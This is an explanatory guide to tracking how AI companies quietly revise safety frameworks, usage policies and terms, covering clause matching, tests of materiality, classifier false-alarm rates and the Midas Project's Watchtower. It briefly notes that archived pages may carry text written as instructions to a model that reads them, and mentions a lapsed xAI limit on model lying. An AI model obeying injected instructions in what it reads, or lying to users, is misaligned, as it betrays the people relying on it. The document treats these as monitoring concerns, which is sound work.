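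| News posts and executives' social media | Warning of a change, or a promise made nowhere else | OpenAI's August post that Astra might reach "Critical" |
| Securities filings | Dated statements that lawyers have checked | Anthropic's threshold for automated research |

The monitoring workload grows quickly. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks the policies of 59 AI platforms, follows 17 documents from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic. In October 2026 it still listed Google DeepMind as "monitoring pending", with no provisions recorded. Someone who saw no alerts about Google DeepMind could easily have assumed that its policies had not changed.

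Copies of usage policies and terms need to be saved from several countries, because an update may not apply everywhere. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) describes how Meta left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of a December 2025 policy update that let it use people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertising.

Trackers can also test the models themselves. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked OpenAI and DeepSeek models about more than 400 social issues and recorded which requests the models refused. They found evidence that this can detect policy changes that a company never announced. The method suits rules about what a model will discuss, but it can't show whether a company still has outsiders test its models for weapons risks, because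 a model's ordinary answers don't reveal that.

### Matching old clauses with new ones

Before judging a change, a tracker has to find which new clause replaced which old one. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, did this for 74 versions of AI developers' privacy policies, using a simple rule:

1. Ignore every sentence that appears unchanged in both versions.
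2. Pair each remaining old sentence with the most similar new sentence that has no partner yet.
3. If the similarity score is above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, call the sentence modified. Otherwise call the old sentence deleted.
4. Call any new sentence without a partner an addition.

This produced 3,463 edits. The score measures only how much text two sentences share. "We will test every model" and "We may test every model" score about 0.85, although the second sentence no longer obliges the company to test anything. A company could also completely reword a sentence without changing its meaning, and the two versions could score below 0.5, making it look as if the company had deleted one promise and added another. The score is useful for putting two clauses side by side, but a person or a better program has to judge whether the meaning changed.

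Safety frameworks need a looser match because companies often reorganise them. Zhu pairs each old commitment with whatever passage in the new version covers the same subject, wherever it appears, then rereads the new version for commitments with no predecessor. A tracker who skips the second reading could miss important additions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a footnote saying that models derived from one below its "High" level, for instance by fine-tuning, would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI's change log doesn't mention the footnote.

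A clause missing from a policy's new version may have moved to another document. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, it removed its detailed commitment to audit its security program, but a more general statement about independent reviews remained in the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's announcement didn't link the removed commitment to that statement. A tracker should search the company's other documents before labelling any promise "dropped".

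### Testing whether a change is material

Once the clauses are side by side, a reader can catch most of the ways a promise can weaken by checking six things: who is bound, how strong the verb is, what triggers the duty, when it is due, what exceptions there are, and which models it covers. Zhu's six tests are similar, but also cover whether the company must still disclose as much and whether the same result still has the same consequence.

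Zhu ranks verbs in four levels by strength of commitment. The top level contains "must", "will" and plain statements of practice such as "we test". Next come "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend". One company wrote that its safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through simulated attacks. In the next version, this became "may be updated if deemed necessary", which is two levels lower.

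If a company promises tests "including" tests for cyberattacks, Zhu treats the cyberattack tests as part of the promise, so deleting the mention of them is a material change. An item introduced by "for example" only illustrates the rule, so the company can delete it without changing what it must do.

The questions can be applied to two versions of Meta's rule for a model that its own tests rate as "high" risk. Meta published the rule in version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025 and revised it in version 2, released in April 2026 under a new title.

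| Question | Version 1.1 | Version 2 | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Meta | Meta | No |
| How strong is the verb? | "will not release" | "will not deploy" | No |
| What triggers the duty? | Evaluations indicate that the model is high risk | Tests before safeguards suggest that the model is high risk | Slightly |
| When is it due? | Before any external release | Before any external release | No |
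| What exceptions are there? | None in the sentence | Meta has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Yes |
| Which models? | Meta's frontier models | Meta's frontier models | Not in this clause |

To see whether the new exception matters, suppose Meta's tests show that a model could help with a catastrophic attack, but Meta also has strong evidence that its safeguards would work. The sentence in version 1.1 forbids releasing the model and the one in version 2 allows it, so the change is material.

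Version 2 can reasonably be read as stricter than version 1.1. Version 1.1 also told Meta to add safeguards until the risk was moderate, which suggests that Meta could then release the model, while version 2 requires evidence that the safeguards can withstand attacks. Zhu marked the change as going in both directions and, by a fixed rule for such cases, counted it as weakened. A tracker should publish both readings. The text label is easier to assign. Meta wrote in its change log that the measure had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so this is an open revision.

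Meta had already changed the same rule once without notice. By 28 March 2025 it had replaced the file for version 1.1 with a different text under the same version number. In the rule on high-risk models, "a catastrophic outcome" became "a threat scenario". Meta also deleted "match or" from its description of the models the framework covers, so a model that equalled the best existing ones without surpassing them was covered in February but not in the replacement. Zhu found no account of these changes from Meta. The other eight replaced files in Zhu's collection had only trivial differences, such as a corrected surname, but nobody could have known that without comparing the versions.

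A company can also loosen a rule by changing a definition the rule depends on. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's first threshold for automated research covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" this way, and compares the pace with unspecified "historical rates". A model that could double the pace of research, but that Google hadn't yet used to do so, would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, even if the rules that depend on the threshold stayed the same. Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Each record should therefore list the definitions it relies on, so that a change to one prompts a review of every record that uses it.

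### Checking the company's own account

Once a change proves material, the next step is to check whether it appears in the change log, the version page and the announcement. Often it is only partly described there. In February 2026, Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it at least every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers could tell that the schedule had changed, but not that reviews could become half as frequent. A tracker needs a label for such cases, such as "partly listed", or it will either accuse Microsoft of hiding the change or give it full credit for disclosing it.

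In Zhu's data, companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the commitments they weakened and 52% of those they strengthened. If a vague mention counts as disclosure, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So when companies weakened a commitment, they tended to mention its subject without saying whether it had become weaker or stronger. Vague entries in a change log are worth following up first.

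A redline, in which the company marks every alteration, makes detection much easier. Anthropic's redline for RSP version 3.1 marked 15 differences, nine of which made up five material changes. The company's change log and version note clearly identified only three of the five. The redline didn't show whether the other two strengthened or weakened the policy, so a tracker still had to work that out.

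### What language models can do

The 2025 survey *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* reported that nobody had yet tried to summarize changes in companies' practices automatically. Several projects now do something close to this. In *Terms of Service Tracker*, eric-mc2 describes ToS Watch, a free service that compares copies of terms from the Wayback Machine and uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to rate how significant each change is.

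ConductAtlas labels each change by severity. In October 2026 it gave a "medium" label to a change in which the coding tool Cursor deleted its statement that it does not sell personal data. A later Cursor update that changed a date and the wording on payment information got the same label, so readers have to read both changes to tell which is more serious.

Neither project's description gives an error rate. The most useful figures come from Zhu, who had language models code the same clauses repeatedly and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two Claude models that had not done the original coding checked a sample of 50 commitments:

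| Question | Agreement with the final codes |
|---|---|
| Is the change material? | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| Did the promise get stronger or weaker, move, or disappear? | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Did the company announce the change, mention it vaguely, or omit it? | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Models are apparently good at detecting that a promise changed, but much less reliable at determining whether the company acknowledged the change. An accusation of silent revision depends on that second judgement.

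People also find it hard to tell whether a company announced a change. After the models disagreed with some of the codes, Zhu reread 249 rows and moved 84 from "silent" to "partly announced". This recoding alone cut the share of material changes that companies hadn't mentioned at all from 53% to about 30%. The models were useful here as a check on a person's judgement.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because no coder was independent of Zhu's rules. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote several of the policies. A tracker that uses a model should add a second model from another developer and have people who didn't write the rules code a sample independently. Tao and colleagues' two human annotators agreed on 92.8% of edits, but they were sorting the edits by topic, which is a simpler task.

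Software can easily confirm that every passage a model quotes appears in the saved document, and Zhu ran 2,130 such checks. Trackers also have to treat each saved page as untrusted input, because it might contain text written as an instruction to the model that reads it. ToS Watch's developer thinks this is unlikely, but it matters more when the companies being tracked have a reason to want a mild rating.

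### Why most alerts will be false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when material changes are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tracker finds 500 differences a month across its saved documents, and 10 of them are material. If its classifier catches 90% of the material differences and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag about 34 differences a month, of which about 25 will be false alarms.

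It catches 9 of the 10 and also flags 5% of the other 490, which is about 25. Roughly one in four of the tracker's 34 alerts is real.

| Classifier | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9 | 25 | 27% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%, after a filter removes half the trivial differences | 9 | 12 | 42% |

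Catching every real change hardly improves the share of flags that are correct. Reducing false flags improves it a great deal, and so does removing menus, dates and company names before running the classifier.

In safety frameworks, by contrast, material changes are common, affecting about 480 of the 710 commitments in Zhu's data. The same hypothetical classifier would flag about 432 of those and only 12 others, so 97% of its alerts would be correct. But it would also miss 48 material changes, any of which could affect the promise to pause. People should therefore read every difference in frameworks and compliance documents, and use a classifier to sort the much larger number of differences in terms, usage policies and web pages.

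People also have to review the alerts before publication. Since one alert in four is real, a tracker that posted them automatically would wrongly accuse companies about 25 times a month, and people would soon stop paying attention to it. A reviewer can look for the promise in another document, check whether the old wording was ambiguous, and describe the situation in which the change matters. If each review takes 20 minutes, 34 alerts take about 11 hours a month, which is manageable for a small organisation.

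Checking a few unflagged differences is sensible but won't find many of the material changes that were missed. In the example, about 466 differences go unflagged each month and one of them is material. A reviewer who read 50 at random would have an 11% chance of finding it.

### The Midas Project's Watchtower

The Midas Project's Watchtower is the closest thing to this system. According to Zhu, it includes edits that the companies didn't announce. It also covers cases where the text stayed the same, so it has to draw on system cards, benchmark scores and launch posts as well as policies. Gallagher's accounts of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each link to a longer Watchtower analysis.

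Giving a company the chance to reply is fair, and it can also bring out new information. Google, for example, mentioned further safety tests of the updated Deep Think only when the Midas Project asked a second time. A tracker learns more by asking a question that a document or a date can answer, such as "On what day did you finish those tests?", than by asking for general comment. It can publish the two texts immediately, since they are public, and wait a few days for the company's reply before publishing its own judgement.

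Watchtower grew out of a very small operation. When the Midas Project requested funding in its first year, its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only full-time employee. With less than $25,000 and some volunteers, the group had built a "change monitoring platform" for AI safety and run several campaigns. Johnston later said that its largest institutional grant was $31,000, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for about a year. The budget may well be larger now, but these figures show that the basic work is cheap.

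The Midas Project takes no contributions from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders, which removes one conflict of interest. Another remains because the group also runs campaigns, such as a petition against OpenAI that it co-led and an effort to press an AI coding start-up to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Campaigners have more reason to look for broken promises than to record kept ones. Zhu also notes that Watchtower has no defined measure and doesn't report how reliably it codes changes. The Midas Project would help with both problems by publishing its rule for what counts as a change and the checks that found nothing.

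Tracking can have legal consequences too. *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, covers OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics. An organisation with one or two employees would struggle to answer a subpoena and keep up daily monitoring at the same time. It should decide in advance who would take over the monitoring, and write its working notes knowing it may have to hand them over.

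### Rules from climate tracking

The 320 climate targets that disappeared suggest four rules for AI trackers.

One way to detect silent revisions is to keep every record open after its deadline. Anthropic's proposal on independent evaluators, for example, is due by 15 December 2026, so that record should come up for review on 16 December whether or not any page has changed. Most AI promises have no date, so each model release should trigger a review of every promise that the company must keep before or at a release, including one-off promises such as Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

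A tracker should also record when a commitment is removed. In December 2025, xAI's framework still contained a 50% limit on lying. Zhu found that the version of 30 June 2026 had replaced the limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, and found no explanation from xAI. A model that lied 60% of the time would have failed the old rule, but xAI can now use its own judgement to decide whether that is acceptable. A database of only current commitments would omit the old limit, which xAI appears to have broken in 2025.

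The weeks before a release deserve extra attention, as Anthropic's narrower security requirement showed. Tao and colleagues found that AI developers often update their privacy policies alongside product launches, and respond to regulators more slowly. Outsiders rarely know release dates in advance, so someone should also reread every change from the previous 60 days after each launch, including those the classifier dismissed. An edit that looked trivial in April may be important if the old wording would have covered a model released in May.

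Trackers shouldn't overwrite their own past judgements either. Zhu's released data include the first codes beside the final ones, with notes on why they changed, so readers can recompute the results with either set. If a tracker changes an entry from "silent" to "partly listed" after a company complains, it should show both labels, the date and the complaint.

### How to test the tracker

None of the tools described here appears to have published a test of how many revisions it catches. Zhu's collection makes one possible. A fair test would go like this:

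1. Choose known revisions of different kinds: a rewritten clause, a replaced file, a promise that moved, a changed definition and a promise that became stricter. The retreats from pause pledges that Axios reported would supply well-known cases.
2. Add trivial edits, such as the corrected surname, to count false alarms.
3. Fix the classifier's instructions and the reviewers' rules before they see any of these cases.
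4. Feed in the saved copies in date order, with nothing that became public later.
5. Report the share found, for each kind of revision, the number of false alerts, and the delay from the change to the alert and to publication.

The share of known revisions that a tracker finds needs a margin of error. If a tracker found 27 of 30, it would score 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 97%. Thirty cases are enough to distinguish a good tracker from a poor one, but not a 90% detection rate from an 85% one.

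People notice changes to famous documents quickly. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler's objection to OpenAI's revised framework the day after it was published in April 2025, and Mowshowitz warned readers that OpenAI's change log was incomplete. An automated system would have added little speed there, but it would have been more useful for Meta's replaced file. If nobody reported that change before Zhu's study of September 2026, it went unnoticed for about 18 months.

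Delay in publishing a revision matters most when a model release is close. If a tracker had caught Anthropic's security change within a day of 14 May 2025, reviewed it in two days and given the company three days to reply, it would have published on 20 May, two days before Claude Opus 4 came out. A tracker that reviewed its alerts once a month could have published too late for anyone to object before the release. The test should therefore report the average delay and how many revisions the tracker would have made public before the next model release.

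A tracker could catch every known revision and still miss the kinds of change that everyone misses, because known revisions are the ones somebody has already found. One way to test for this is to have a colleague plant changes in copies of real frameworks, such as turning a "will" into a "may", adding an exception in a footnote or narrowing a definition. The colleague then mixes the altered copies with genuine ones without telling the reviewers. The altered copies must never reach the public archive, and the colleague should keep a list of every planted change so that nobody later mistakes one for the company's own.
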